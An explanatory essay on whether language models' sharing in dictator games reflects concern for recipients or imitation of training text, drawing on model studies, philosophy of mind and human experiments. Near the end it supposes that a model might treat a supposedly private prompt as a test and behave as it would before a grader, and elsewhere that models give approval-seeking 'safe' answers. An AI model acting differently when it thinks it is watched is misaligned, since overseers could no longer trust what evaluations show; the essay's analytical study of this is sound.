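# Altruism or imitation: what explains sharing by language models

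## The dictator game and how language models come to play it

The dictator game is an experiment in which one player alone decides how to split a sum of money with a recipient who cannot respond. Researchers have used it since the 1980s as a simple measure of people's generosity, and have more recently begun to run it on large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. In *Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave a plainly worded $100 version to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small model from Meta that anyone can download. The model gave the other player an average of $46.40. In *Benevolent Dictators?*, Einwiller, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues (2025) tested eight models from eight companies and found that most models' offers centred on an even split.

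Many people would do the same, and two different explanations fit. Something in the model may respond to what happens to the other player, or the model may be continuing a pattern it learned from a lot of text in which decent people split things evenly. Both explanations predict an answer near $50. Their predictions differ in situations that don't look like sharing, where a pattern learned from examples of sharing may not apply.

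### The rules, and what people do

In the dictator game, the dictator decides how much of a sum, say $100, to give the recipient and keeps the rest. The game then ends, and the recipient cannot refuse, retaliate or return the favour. It is a cut-down version of the older ultimatum game, in which the second player can reject the offer and leave both with nothing, so even a selfish proposer has a reason to offer something.

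A selfish dictator has no reason to give, since every dollar given away is lost and brings nothing in return. *Do people expect different behavior from large language models* (2026) describes giving nothing as both the choice of someone who cares only about money and the equilibrium in standard economic theory.

Many people depart from that prediction. Engel (2011), in *Dictator games*, pooled the results of more than a hundred experiments from the preceding 25 years and found that dictators gave away about 28% of the money on average. The average predicts individual choices poorly because the choices have peaks at zero and at half. About 36% of dictators gave nothing, so those who gave anything gave a little over 40% on average. This pattern suits hurdle models, one of the families of statistical models that Engel fitted, which treat whether to give and how much to give as two separate decisions.

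The 28% figure has held up reasonably well. FORRT's *Dictator games*, an entry in a catalogue of attempts to reproduce published research, lists a 2014 re-analysis by Le Zhang and Andreas Ortmann, who found Engel's results robust with one important exception. Engel had reported no significant effect in experiments that let the dictator take money from the recipient as well as give it, but Zhang and Ortmann found that this option reduces giving. The figure also describes a particular group of people, because the experiments behind benchmarks of this kind drew mostly on university participants in Europe, North America and Israel, according to *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (Bin Tareaf, 2026).

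So a model that gives $46 is more generous than the average person in the laboratory, and close to the average person who gives anything. It is not obvious which comparison is right. Most studies of models use the overall average of 28%, and models often miss it. None of the twelve openly available models that Bin Tareaf tested matched it to within five percentage points.

### How a model produces a number

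"The model gives $50" is shorthand for saying that a researcher sent the model some text and found that amount in the text it produced.

Zhang and colleagues used a nearly minimal prompt. Their system message (a standing instruction that comes before the user's message) describes the model as a decision maker partnered with another player. In the user message, they ask the model to divide $100 and output only the other player's share, as a whole number. The model breaks this text into tokens (words or pieces of words), passes them through many layers of arithmetic, and then assigns a probability to every token that could come next.

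In ordinary use, the software then draws one token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process. A setting called temperature controls how often it draws less likely tokens. Zhang and colleagues skipped the draw and read the probabilities directly. They kept the ten most likely next tokens, discarded any that were not valid amounts, rescaled the rest so that they summed to one, and took the weighted average. Suppose, for example, that "50" has a probability of 0.70, "40" has 0.15, "0" has 0.05, and the remaining 0.10 belongs to tokens that are not amounts. The probabilities of the valid amounts add up to 0.90, so the average gift is (0.70 × 50 + 0.15 × 40 + 0.05 × 0) / 0.90, or about $45.60. The model might never print that number, which is an average over possible answers, most of them an even split.

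Other researchers take the amount from the model's finished text. *Modeling Human Behavior with Type Vectors Using AI* (2026) prompts the model to put the sum for the other player in square brackets so that a script can extract it. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) varies the pot from $5 to $15 in whole dollars and divides each gift by its pot so that results from different pots can be compared.

Einwiller and colleagues set no limit on the length of the models' answers. They wrote ten neutral wordings of the task and ran each one ten times, for up to 100 answers per model in each condition. A second call to the same model then extracted two amounts from each answer or marked it as a refusal. Free-form answers can include a justification alongside the number, which a model told to print only an integer cannot give. The drawback is that each model interprets its own answers.

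In all of these set-ups, the money exists only in the prompt. A person who gives away $28 in a laboratory goes home with $28 less, but for a model the only change is a smaller number after the words "you keep", which may not be a real loss. Einwiller and colleagues list the absence of self-interest or goals among the possible reasons for the generosity they found, since a player with no use for money gives up little by splitting it evenly.

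### What the two stages of training could teach

Developers build a model like this in two main stages, and either could have taught it to share. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026), a paper from Anthropic, which makes Claude, describes both stages plainly.

In the first stage, pretraining, the model receives the opening of a document, such as a book, news article, forum thread or piece of computer code, and has to predict what comes next. Training on a vast quantity of text adjusts the model's internal numbers, called parameters, to improve its predictions. The result is a base model, which only continues text. Predicting text well takes more than repeating stock phrases. Marks and colleagues give the example of a story in which Linda asks a former colleague, David, to recommend her for a job that he secretly wants himself. To continue the story plausibly, a model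 has to keep track of what Linda and David each want and know.

Pretraining could therefore teach sharing in several ways. The training text contains many examples of people dividing restaurant bills, cakes and inheritances equally, and many remarks about those who took more than their share. It also contains much of the research literature on dictator games, along with the results. Finally, it contains many characters who give because they care about someone, and the model must also learn to predict their behaviour.

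Post-training, the second stage, turns the base model into an assistant. Developers give it dialogues between a user and an assistant and adjust its parameters to favour some replies over others. Marks and colleagues describe reinforcing helpful, accurate and thoughtful replies and making harmful or inaccurate ones less likely. This can affect how a model plays a sharing game even if the training includes no such games. If training favours considerate replies over grasping ones across thousands of unrelated conversations, the model may also become unlikely to answer "I keep all of it" in the dictator game.

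Some evidence suggests that the developer's choices matter. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) compares models from several companies across a range of strategic games. A model's developer explains more of the variation in cooperation and trust than its size, generation or reasoning ability. Four of Anthropic's most capable models cooperated between 69% and 71.5% of the time, while OpenAI's two newest small models cooperated between 1.5% and 6.3% of the time. The paper attributes the difference to each company's training pipeline. This is only weak evidence that post-training is responsible, because companies also choose their own pretraining text and the comparison does not separate the effects of pretraining and post-training.

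### Altruism, norms and dispositions

Altruism can refer to a behaviour or a motive. Behavioural altruism means giving something up to benefit another person, so anyone who gives away $28 in the laboratory has shown it, even if they did so to look good. Altruism as a motive means giving because of what the money will do for the recipient. *Sparks of Rationality* mentions altruism, fairness norms and concern for one's self-image as the usual explanations for a dictator's gift, and only the first of these is altruism as a motive.

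A sharing norm is a socially recognised rule about how much one ought to give, such as splitting equally. *Do people expect different behavior from large language models* describes one theory of how such a rule leads people to give. In this theory, dictators feel discomfort when they depart from the equal split, and the amount depends on how far they depart from it and how inclined they are to follow rules in general.

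A norm can closely mimic concern for the other person. Suppose a player dividing $100 cares only about money, apart from disliking to break the half-and-half rule, and that this discomfort, in dollars, is the square of the shortfall from $50, divided by 44. Giving nothing leaves the player with $100 and about $57 of discomfort, a net value of $43. Giving $50 leaves $50 and no discomfort. Giving $28 leaves $72 and $11 of discomfort, a net value of $61, the highest for any gift.

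A second player has never heard of the rule but cares about the stranger. Her satisfaction is ln(100 − x) + 0.39 ln(x). The logarithms mean that an extra dollar matters less to whoever already has more, and 0.39 is the weight she puts on the stranger's side. She does best by giving x = 100 × 0.39 / 1.39, which is again $28. For any gift between zero and half, we can choose constants that lead both players to give that amount.

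The last term is disposition, a stable tendency to choose in a certain way across many situations, including unfamiliar ones. It implies nothing about feelings or consciousness. One generous answer is not evidence for or against a disposition, which is a pattern across many choices.

### Five explanations for an even split

A model's answer of "50" to the $100 prompt has at least five possible explanations, and more than one may be true.

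The simplest explanation is recall: the model recognises the experiment and reproduces what was written about it in its training data. That data includes reports that dictators often give half, so the model outputs half. People who run these experiments worry about this. In a footnote to *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"*, Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025) describe informal tests from early 2024 in which most models, when asked, attributed their ultimatum-game choices to the existing literature.

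Bin Tareaf found a pattern in the same game that looks very much like recall. In an altered version, a responder who rejected an offer received a fixed 40 points, so rejecting anything below 40 earned more than accepting it. Qwen3-32B, an open model from Alibaba, rejected offers of up to 30 but accepted 33 and 37. Its cut-off was roughly a third of the pot, the threshold that researchers conventionally report for people, rather than the 40 points that the new payoffs favoured. However, Flint Ashery and colleagues argue that a model may recognise a game and still follow the prompt as written instead of copying a known answer.

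The cued-norm explanation is that wording which resembles a sharing situation triggers a customary answer, even if the model knows nothing about the experiment. "Divide", "another player" and a round sum would be enough to prompt "half", much as two children and one cake would. Zhang and colleagues give a similar warning that a model may be responding to cues specific to one setting rather than to any general pattern of social choice.

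Another explanation is that the model is simulating a character and gives what that person or assistant would give. It gives less when the prompt opens by describing a selfish decision maker than when it describes a generous one. Without a description, the model still portrays a character, the Assistant, and a kind Assistant splits evenly because a kind person would. Marks and colleagues hold that pretraining teaches a model to simulate many characters and that post-training selects and refines the Assistant from among them, whose traits then largely determine how the finished model behaves.

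Assistant habit is the explanation that training as a helpful assistant taught the model to give answers that look fair. Einwiller and colleagues suggest that models may over-rely on fairness "as a safe or normative answer". On this explanation, the model offers half because nobody objects to that answer, much as a customer-service agent apologizes before finding out who was at fault. Unlike playing a kind character, this doesn't require the model to have any picture of who is speaking, only that similar replies were rewarded in training.

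The fifth candidate is an other-regarding disposition, meaning that the model's choices depend on what happens to the recipient, however the situation is worded. If such a model is told that a fee will consume the whole transfer before it arrives, it should stop giving, even though the prompt still seems to invite sharing. In a scheduling task where one option would ruin someone's week in a way that is easy to miss, it should count that against the option even though no one has mentioned fairness. It is unclear where in the system such a disposition would sit. It might be a trait of the Assistant that the model portrays. Anthropic's *persona selection model*, a shorter companion to the essay by Marks and colleagues, leaves open whether post-training also gives models goals of their own beyond producing plausible text, and concern for recipients could in principle be one of them.

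## What would count as a disposition rather than imitation

Language models learned to share from human writing. Nobody disputes this, but it is compatible with all five explanations of the even split. People often conclude from it that a model is only imitating and has no other-regarding disposition, but whether that is true depends on what happens inside the model when it reads a prompt and outputs "50".

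### Learned from text, so only imitation?

In *Deflating Deflationism*, Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues (2025) call this kind of argument etiological, meaning that it uses the causal history of a behaviour to challenge claims that there is a mind behind it. They conclude that it isn't decisive. The usual reply is that people also learn to share by copying. For example, a woman's parents may have made her break every biscuit in half for her brother. The same childhood could lead her to still halve things at thirty because that is what people do, or because she has come to care whether he eats.

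The philosopher Daniel Dennett (1981) makes a similar point in *True Believers*. A behaviourist might say that a man wants ice cream because eating it has rewarded him before. Dennett replies that even if that were the whole history, we would learn very little from it about how the machinery inside the man now regulates what he does.

The reply about copying only removes a bad argument. It applies equally to the woman who halves biscuits out of habit, so it can't show that a model resembles the one who minds. It also leaves out a difference between a child and a model. A child who learns to share already wants the biscuit and can see her brother cry, so she can connect the rule to her own wants and his distress. A model in pretraining has only text and a measure of how well it predicted that text. Whether it ends up with anything more than the rule depends on what training produced.

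*Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (Goldstein and Levinstein, 2024) describes two experiments showing that small networks can do more than memorise their training examples. In one, Neel Nanda and colleagues trained a network on modular addition, the arithmetic of clock faces, where 9 plus 5 makes 2. Early on, the network got every training problem right but did badly on new ones, because it had memorised the answers. After about 10,000 passes through the data, it had learned a general method that also solved the new problems, and it then lost the memorised answers. The training examples and the network's answers to them were the same before and after the change, so only its answers to new problems showed that the mechanism had changed.

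In the other experiment, Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a language model on lists of moves from the board game Othello, without the rules or any picture of a board. They then trained probes, small separate programs that read a model's internal activity, to work out whether each of the 64 squares was black, white or empty. The probes were wrong only 1.7% of the time. A probe can pick up information that the model never uses, so the researchers also edited the activity to change the state of a square, and the model's predicted moves changed to match the edited board. In a further test, they left every game that began with a particular one of the four possible opening moves out of the training data, and the model played those games as well as the others. The model had learned to keep track of the board, although it was trained only to predict the next move in a transcript.

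A model trained to imitate people who share could, in principle, learn to keep track of what recipients get, but it may not have needed to. Othello has strict rules, and a model can't predict legal moves for long without representing something like a board. A model can often predict human writing about sharing without tracking what recipients get, because "half" is a good guess in most of the situations people write about.

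### Block's machine

Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, examine the view that language models are like photocopiers or printing presses, which pass on what people have written and create nothing new. They partly defend this view, arguing that even a new sentence may inherit its meaning from human originals, but they think it faces a problem when models use new names for new things. On this view, when a model shares, any generosity in its answer would belong to the people who wrote the training text.

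A 1981 thought experiment helps distinguish a disposition from imitation. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, the philosopher Ned Block imagines programmers who write out every conversation that someone could type in an hour and in which one side always replies sensibly. To keep the replies consistent, they might write whatever Block's Aunt Bertha would say. A very simple machine stores these conversations. When a questioner types a sentence, the machine finds all the conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and prints the next line. After each further sentence from the questioner, it searches for conversations that match the whole exchange so far and picks again. The machine would converse as well as Aunt Bertha, but Block says that it "has the intelligence of a toaster", since the programmers thought of all its replies, including any clever puns.

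Block objects that his machine answers a question by looking up a line. This differs from the etiological argument, because he accepts that people could build a machine with its own intelligence by giving it general ways of learning and solving problems, just as our intelligence is ours even though our parents contributed a lot to it.

Suppose a generous woman writes down what she would give in response to every possible sharing prompt, and a program looks up her answers. The program stops giving when a fee would use up the transfer, because she would have stopped. No prompt could distinguish its answers from hers. Yet the program does not consider the recipient when it chooses, because the woman already did that when she wrote the list.

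One objection is that such a machine could never exist. Block himself calculates that with 10<sup>15</sup> meaningful twenty-word sentences and a hundred sentences in an hour, the list would have 10<sup>1500</sup> entries, more than the number of particles in the universe. He answers that the machine only has to be logically possible, because he is attacking a claim about what intelligence *is*. His conclusion therefore stands, but it is less useful for judging real models, which have finite memory. If a real model does well over a wide enough range of unfamiliar prompts, it can't be looking everything up.

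Sharing games vary much less than conversation does. A hundred pot sizes, twenty transfer multipliers, fifty kinds of recipient and a thousand wordings make 100 million combinations. Even a small model like Llama-3.1-8B has 8 billion parameters, so storage wouldn't rule out a rough lookup table of that size. A better reason to doubt that a model has one is that nobody ever wrote most of the entries. So a few cases unlike anything in print are better evidence than thousands of rewordings of the $100 game.

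Block also observes that a person who feels no pain but badly wants to seem in pain could behave exactly like someone in pain. It is much harder to see how an unintelligent person could pretend to be intelligent, since pretending that well would take intelligence. Altruism as a motive is like pain in this respect, because a selfish player with a strong enough reason to look generous will give in every game that anyone is watching. Behaviour is therefore weaker evidence of a motive than of an ability.

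### Dennett's standard: does it predict?

Dennett takes nearly the opposite view from Block. In his intentional stance, we predict a thing's behaviour by treating it as a rational agent. We work out what it ought to believe given its situation and what it ought to want given its purposes, then predict that it will act to get what it wants. Dennett holds that if this method predicts a thing's behaviour reliably and in great detail, that is enough for it to be "in the fullest sense of the word a believer".

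If a thing had beliefs and desires whenever ascribing them correctly predicted its behaviour, far too many things would seem to qualify. Dennett raises the case of the lectern he is speaking from, which we could describe as believing that it stands at the centre of the civilised world and wanting to stay there. The description correctly predicts that the lectern won't move. He answers that we already knew it wouldn't move and chose the beliefs and desires to fit, so the description gave us no new predictive power. Researchers can easily make the same mistake with models. If they say that a model values equality after it gives $50, and then say that it values the total after it gives $75, they are choosing a value to fit each result rather than predicting it.

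In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) turn Dennett's standard into a measurement. They gave models 500 cases in each of three areas: whether to test a patient for kidney disease, whether another player in the party game Werewolf is the werewolf, and which of two conditions in a social science experiment would score higher. They asked for 16 outputs on each case, some probabilities and some decisions or bets. They inferred a single number, the model's degree of belief, from some of its answers and used it to predict the others.

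A flexible enough rule for turning a single number, the strength of a belief, into answers could fit any behaviour. Smolin and Wilder therefore allowed only simple rules, under which a stronger belief makes an action steadily more likely or steadily less likely. For the most capable models, the predictions ranked cases in the right order roughly 80% to 95% of the time. They stayed accurate for ways of framing the decision, and for whole subject areas, that the researchers had left out when fitting the rules. Predictions for weaker models were much less accurate.

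The study is about beliefs, but its method could also be used to study altruism. We could estimate how much weight a model puts on the recipient in one set of games, then use that fixed weight to predict its choices in tasks that share none of the wording. If the predictions succeed, Dennett would say that the model has the preference that the weight describes. Failure would mean that the model has no single weight of this kind.

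A familiar objection to Dennett is that a model is only predicting tokens, so talk of its preferences is pointless. Dennett answers with a story about Martians who can predict everything people do from the motions of particles, without thinking of people as believing or wanting anything. He says these Martians would still miss something real. A stockbroker can order 500 shares of General Motors with countless different movements of the fingers and vocal cords, and only someone who recognizes an order for shares can see what those movements have in common. In the same way, if a model's gifts vary with the recipient's payoff across many wordings, that pattern is real even though arithmetic produces every token.

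The other objection is that Block's machine passes Dennett's test but still seems to have no mind. Dennett's best reply is that brute-force designs become too large to build as the behaviour we ask for becomes more varied, so any real system that behaves well enough must have a compact internal representation of its world. I find this persuasive for conversation but much less so for dictator games, where about the simplest possible mechanism, a habit of saying "half", would be enough.

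Failures need to be interpreted as carefully as successes. Grzankowski and colleagues describe a "robustness strategy": if a system with some capacity should succeed at every task of a certain type, then failing one should make us less confident that it has the capacity. They add that a system can have an ability and fail to show it. Models have miscounted the r's in "strawberry" because their input arrives in chunks such as "str", "aw" and "berry" instead of letters. Likewise, a model that still gives $50 when a fee takes most of the transfer may have miscalculated. An experimenter should check by asking it how much the recipient would receive. If it answers correctly and gives $50 anyway, the failure counts against an other-regarding disposition.

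### Role play and simulators

*Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) suggests describing a chatbot as playing a part. In its simplest example, hidden text at the start of a conversation introduces a friendly, helpful assistant, and the model continues the dialogue as such a character would. The model can also shift into a different part as the conversation goes on.

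They prefer a refinement of this idea from "Simulators", a 2022 essay by the writer Janus, which treats the model as a simulator that can produce countless characters, or simulacra, and never settles on just one. They illustrate this with the game of twenty questions. A player asks a chatbot to think of an object, questions it, gives up, and asks what the object was. The chatbot names something that fits all its answers. If the player has it generate that last reply again, it may name a different object that fits equally well, because it had never selected one and its answers had only narrowed the range of possible objects.

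When a language model gives away $50, the gift could fit a character who cares about strangers, one who follows rules or one who wants to look good, and the model may not have settled on any of them. If we ask for its reason and regenerate the reply a few times, we might get each of the three. Shanahan and colleagues propose a similar check for false statements, which vary a lot between regenerations when a model is making things up and little when it is playing someone sincere but mistaken. A steady answer across regenerations and contexts would suggest that something has fixed the character, but it wouldn't show what kind of character it is.

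"Role-Play with Large Language Models" concludes that a chatbot is "role-play all the way down" and that the simulator, the model that produces the character, has no beliefs or goals of its own. The main difficulty is that the paper is about base models, and it says the line between simulator and character may begin to break down after post-training. If training makes nearly every conversation produce an assistant who cares what happens to other people, that care is stable enough to count as a disposition, and calling it a role adds little. A defender of the role-play view can reply that users do talk chatbots out of their usual character, so the trait belongs to the character and disappears with it. Researchers can measure how much pressure it takes to make that happen.

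The distinction between disposition and imitation hardly matters for some purposes. Shanahan and colleagues observe that a user who has sent money to a real bank account will take little comfort from learning that the chatbot was only playing a role. The distinction matters just as little to a user who was helped by a role-played kindness.

In a later note, *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"* (2024), Shanahan denies claiming that models are "nothing but" next-word predictors. He is concerned with how people use words. He thinks it is misleading to say that a bare language model, which is completely passive, has beliefs. The warning applies less to a complete system that holds conversations and takes actions.

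### Do models have beliefs and desires?

Goldstein and Levinstein find strong evidence that models have internal states that represent the world, for example in a model trained on Othello games. They leave open whether models have stable dispositions to act, and they consider instability perhaps the most serious threat to the idea that they do. If a small change in a prompt's wording produces a very different choice, it is hard to see the choices as serving any one goal.

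They offer two explanations for why a model seems to have different goals in different conversations. Each conversation may produce a separate agent with its own desires, so that the one playing chess today has no interest in the poem written yesterday. Or a single goal, such as pleasing the user, may lie behind all the variety. Neither explanation does much to show that a model has a stable disposition to care about recipients. Under the first, a model could care about recipients in one conversation and be indifferent in the next, which isn't a disposition of the model. Under the second, the stable goal is close to the assistant-habit explanation, and the recipient matters only when the user would mind how the recipient is treated.

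In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, the philosopher David Chalmers holds that what we talk to is best understood as a virtual entity tied to the memory of one conversation, a view close to the idea of separate agents. He credits this entity with quasi-beliefs and quasi-desires. The prefix "quasi-" makes it possible to discuss how a system behaves without first agreeing on whether it really believes or wants anything. Congdon (2025), in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*, objects that philosophers will eventually have to decide whether a quasi-belief is an actual belief. The objection seems right for deciding whether a model deserves moral credit or has interests of its own, but a quasi-desire for the recipient's good is enough to predict what the model will do with someone else's money.

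What counts as a disposition depends largely on one's theory of mind. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) concludes that a wide range of theories allow language agents, which are systems built around a language model, to have beliefs and desires. Theories based only on behavioural and cognitive dispositions readily allow this, but a theory that requires an internal organisation like a human's may not. *The Outputs of LLMs Are Meaningless* argues that models can't plausibly have the intentions that words need in order to mean anything. Even if that is correct, it doesn't rule out a disposition. Goldstein and Levinstein give the example of a person who recites French sentences by sound alone. The sentences may mean nothing when she says them, but she still has a psychology.

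### The identification problem

Imitation is hard to tell apart from a disposition to share because the two procedures give the same answer to the usual question of how much to give. An imitator draws a gift x from P(x | w), the distribution of gifts that human text makes likely after a prompt with wording w. The recipient affects the result only by being mentioned in w. An other-regarding chooser works out what each player would end up with and picks the outcome it ranks highest. With a $100 pot and a transfer multiplier of m, a gift of x leaves the chooser with 100 − x and the recipient with mx.

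In the ordinary game m is 1, and the chooser and the imitator can both easily arrive at $50. A researcher can separate them by changing the payoffs while keeping the wording almost the same, which should change the chooser's answer. Rewording the game with the same payoffs should change the imitator's answer.

Unfortunately, players who care about the stranger don't all respond in the same way. One player might maximize the sum of the square roots of her own money and the stranger's. A second might maximize the sum of the logarithms instead. A third might be averse to inequality, valuing her own dollars but counting each dollar by which she is ahead of the stranger as a loss of 90 cents. All three give half in the ordinary game.

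| Player | m = 1 | m = 3 | m = ¼ | m = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitator who has learned "half" | $50 | $50 | $50 | $50 |
| Chooser, square roots | $50 | $75 | $20 | $0 |
| Chooser, logarithms | $50 | $50 | $50 | $0 |
| Chooser, averse to inequality | $50 | $25 | $80 | $0 |

When each dollar given becomes three, the player with square-root utility gives more because her gifts now do more good, while the inequality-averse player gives less because a gift of $25 is enough to leave both players with $75. For the player with logarithmic utility, any positive multiplier adds the same constant to every option, so the gift stays the same. A steady gift of $50 therefore doesn't prove imitation, nor does a gift that falls as the multiplier rises prove selfishness. But all three players stop giving when the multiplier is zero, because the recipient would get nothing.

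### When the imitator is good enough

The table's imitator is crude. Human text also includes people who keep their money when they notice that a fee would reduce what their donation delivers, and a better imitator would imitate them too. Suppose it has to predict what a kind person would give when only 35 cents of every dollar reaches the stranger. Probably nobody has written about that exact case, so the most reliable way to predict correctly is to work out what the stranger would receive and how a kind person would weigh it. An imitator that does this contains the chooser's calculation, much as the Othello model contains a representation of the board.

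If a model shares as an altruist would in every case, no behavioural test can distinguish it from one. Dennett would say there is no further difference between them. Block would still want to know how the model produces its choices. He would object to a table of stored answers, but that objection doesn't apply to a model that calculates from the recipient's payoff when it chooses. Its motive for sharing would still be an open question, as it is for people.

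Unless the imitation is perfect, a model's behavior can help distinguish it from a disposition to help. A model that imitates kind people tries to do what a kind person would probably do, while a model with the disposition acts for the recipient's benefit. Their choices differ where kind people tend to make mistakes. Suppose the small print mentions a charge that most donors overlook. The imitator sends the money, as most donors would, but a model that has read the small print and is acting for the recipient's benefit keeps the money or finds another way to help. An imitator may also stop being kind when the prompt calls for a different character.

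Nobody can test every situation, and two models that have behaved identically so far may behave differently in the next task. Knowing how each one reaches its answers is the best way to predict what each will do, so even a follower of Dennett has a reason to examine a model's internal workings. A reasonable standard is that a model has an other-regarding disposition to the extent that its choices depend on what happens to recipients in tasks unlike those it learned from, and continue to do so across the characters that users ordinarily bring out. A model can meet this standard even if the disposition began as a role it learned to play.

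Five kinds of test can help distinguish a disposition to share from imitation. Researchers can change the multiplier, or hide the social wording by presenting the same payoffs as a different problem, such as routing or scheduling. They can change the training, for instance by removing texts about sharing, or compare a base model with its post-trained version. They can also intervene on the model's internal activity, as Li and colleagues did with a model's representation of the Othello board.

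The remaining test adds an exit option. The dictator may leave with $90, in which case the recipient gets nothing and never hears about the game. Someone who cares about the recipient has no reason to leave, since she could stay, give $10 and still have $90. A selfish player also does better by staying and keeping the full $100. Leaving makes sense for someone who would feel obliged to share if she stayed. A model's choice to leave is more informative than a choice to stay, because a model with no use for money has nothing to gain by leaving.

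The predictions below are tendencies. The simulated character and the other-regarding disposition are the hardest rows to tell apart. If the character is a consistent altruist, their predictions match in almost every case.

| Explanation | Changed multiplier | Hidden social wording | Exit option | Changed training | Internal intervention |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | Repeats published results | Giving stops, as nothing resembles the experiment | Repeats published results | Giving changes without the research literature | Gift changes with activity tied to recognising the experiment |
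| Cued norm | Stays near half | Giving stops along with the cues | May leave, since the norm applies only inside the game | Giving falls without everyday examples of sharing | Gift changes with activity tied to sharing words |
| Simulated character | Does what the character would do | Depends on whether the character would notice the recipient | A kind character stays; a reluctant giver leaves | Giving changes with the Assistant's other traits | Gift changes with activity tied to the character |
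| Assistant habit | Stays at whatever split looks fair | Giving fades where fairness is not an obvious issue | Takes the option that is easier to defend | Giving is weaker in the base model and grows in post-training | Gift changes with activity tied to approval |
| Other-regarding disposition | May rise, fall or hold, but stops at zero | Giving continues if the model can work out the effect on the recipient | Stays | Giving survives the loss of sharing examples | Choice changes with activity tied to the recipient's payoff, even without sharing words |

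## How experiments on people separate altruism from following a norm

Economists had trouble separating altruism from norm-following in people long before anyone ran a dictator game on a language model. *On the Interpretation of Giving in Dictator Games* (List, 2007) traces the game to a 1986 experiment by Daniel Kahneman, Jack Knetsch and Richard Thaler, who let students either split $20 evenly with another student or keep $18 of it. Three-quarters chose the even split. Many economists took results like this as evidence that people care about other people's payoffs, and built that concern into their theories. List questions this reading because students around the world give cash to anonymous strangers in laboratories, but hardly anyone does so elsewhere.

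Sceptics changed the game so that people with different motives would make different choices. An altruist cares about what the recipient ends up with. A norm-follower wants to do what one ought to do in the situation. An image-protector wants to avoid looking selfish, whether to the recipient, to an onlooker or to herself. All of them might give $5 out of $10 in the ordinary game, but they would tend to part ways in these versions:

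| Change to the game | Altruist | Norm-follower | Image-protector |
|---|---|---|---|
| A paid exit that the recipient never hears about | Stays | Leaves if the rule binds only people who play | Leaves |
| The recipient's payoff is hidden but free to look up | Looks | Looks if the rule requires it | Avoids looking |
| The dictator may also take money | Gives as before | Gives less if keeping the money now seems acceptable | Gives less, since keeping the money no longer looks like the worst choice |
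| The same final payoffs, reached by taking instead of giving | Chooses the same final split | Follows whatever the rule says about taking | Avoids whatever looks worse |
| An easy way to stop watching someone suffer | Helps anyway | Helps if people in that position ought to | Leaves if nobody would blame her |

### Leaving quietly

Dana, Cain and Dawes (2006), in *What you don't know won't hurt me*, ran the exit version with 40 pairs of students at Carnegie Mellon University who had just finished unrelated surveys. Each dictator divided $10 in whole dollars, knowing that the recipient would later read the same instructions. After the dictator had chosen a division, the experimenters offered the dictator $9 to leave the game. If the dictator accepted, the recipient would get nothing and would never learn that there had been a game.

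Eleven of the 40 took the $9. That choice makes sense for someone who would feel obliged to share if she stayed, but not for an altruist or a purely selfish player.

The dictators may have had other reasons for leaving. They may have wanted to avoid responsibility for the other person, preferred not to have a choice, or assumed that the experimenters wouldn't offer an exit unless they wanted people to use it. Dana and colleagues therefore ran a second study with a private game, in which any gift came with a note telling the recipient it was an additional payment for the day's work. All three reasons apply to the private game too, yet only 1 of 24 dictators left it, compared with 9 of 21 in a repeat of the original. This indicates that dictators left the original game because they didn't want the recipient to know about it.

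To describe this motive, Dana and colleagues adapt a formula that other economists devised for tipping taxi drivers. A dictator with $X who gives m, and who thinks the recipient expects l, gets a utility of

U = X − m − a|l − m|,

where a is her sensitivity to the recipient's expectations. Suppose she has $10 and thinks the recipient expects $5. If a is 2, giving $5 leaves her with a utility of 5, while giving nothing leaves her with 10 − 10 = 0, so she gives. If a is 0.5, she keeps everything and gets 7.5. In both cases she would rather leave, because a recipient who knows nothing expects nothing and the exit is worth a full 9.

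The formula fits the people who left, but it predicts too many exits. It predicts that anyone who gives $2 or more for this reason alone will leave. Across the two studies, 43 dictators in the ordinary game had planned to give something, and 17 of them left while 26 stayed. Some of those who stayed probably cared about the recipient, as Dana and colleagues accept, but a habit of sticking to decisions would also have kept them there.

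A version for language models could start from the prompt that Zhang and colleagues used. After the model has named its gift out of $100, a second message offers it $90 to leave the game. The other player would then get nothing and never learn of the game. In a private version, used as a control, the original prompt says that the other player will receive any gift as part of an unrelated payment. The researcher would vary the wording and swap the order of "stay" and "leave" in half the runs, in case the model favours whichever comes first. If a model leaves the ordinary game but not the private one, that is evidence that it is following a norm cued by the prompt or simulating a character who gives reluctantly. If it leaves both equally often, it may be accepting whatever the latest message offers.

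The exit hides a person from the recipient, but it doesn't hide a model from whoever reads its reply. A human dictator worries about what the recipient will think even though the two will never meet, probably because in ordinary life people do meet again and reputations last. A model has no reputation with the recipient and won't meet them later. If anything has shaped it to look good, it is the scoring of its replies in post-training, and leaving the game doesn't remove the reader. The exit therefore gives a model with an assistant habit no reason to leave, and a decision to stay doesn't show that it is giving for the recipient's sake.

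Privacy is also harder to establish with a model than with a person. A person playing the dictator game can see the sealed box and the unmarked envelope, but a model has only the prompt's assurance that nobody will know. If the model treats the prompt as a likely test, it may act in the "private" game exactly as it would in front of a grader.

### Choosing not to know

*Exploiting Moral Wiggle Room* (Kuang, Dana and Weber, 2007) reported a game in which a dictator chose between two options. Option A paid the dictator $6 and the recipient $1, while option B paid them $5 each. When dictators could see all of these payoffs, 14 of 19 chose B. In another version, they saw only their own payoffs. The recipient's payoffs were equally likely to be the same as before or swapped, so that A paid the recipient $5 and B paid $1. Dictators could click a button to find out which, for free.

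An altruist has good reason to click and see the recipient's payoffs, because she may learn that A is better for both players and that she can take the extra dollar with a clear conscience. Yet 44% of the dictators did not click. Among those whose interests conflicted with the recipient's, 63% chose the selfish option, compared with 26% when all the payoffs were visible. These groups are small, but the effect also appeared in a later double-blind experiment, where the experimenters couldn't match choices to people. The dictator is therefore probably trying to look fair to herself, which is easier if she never finds out that her choice cost someone $4.

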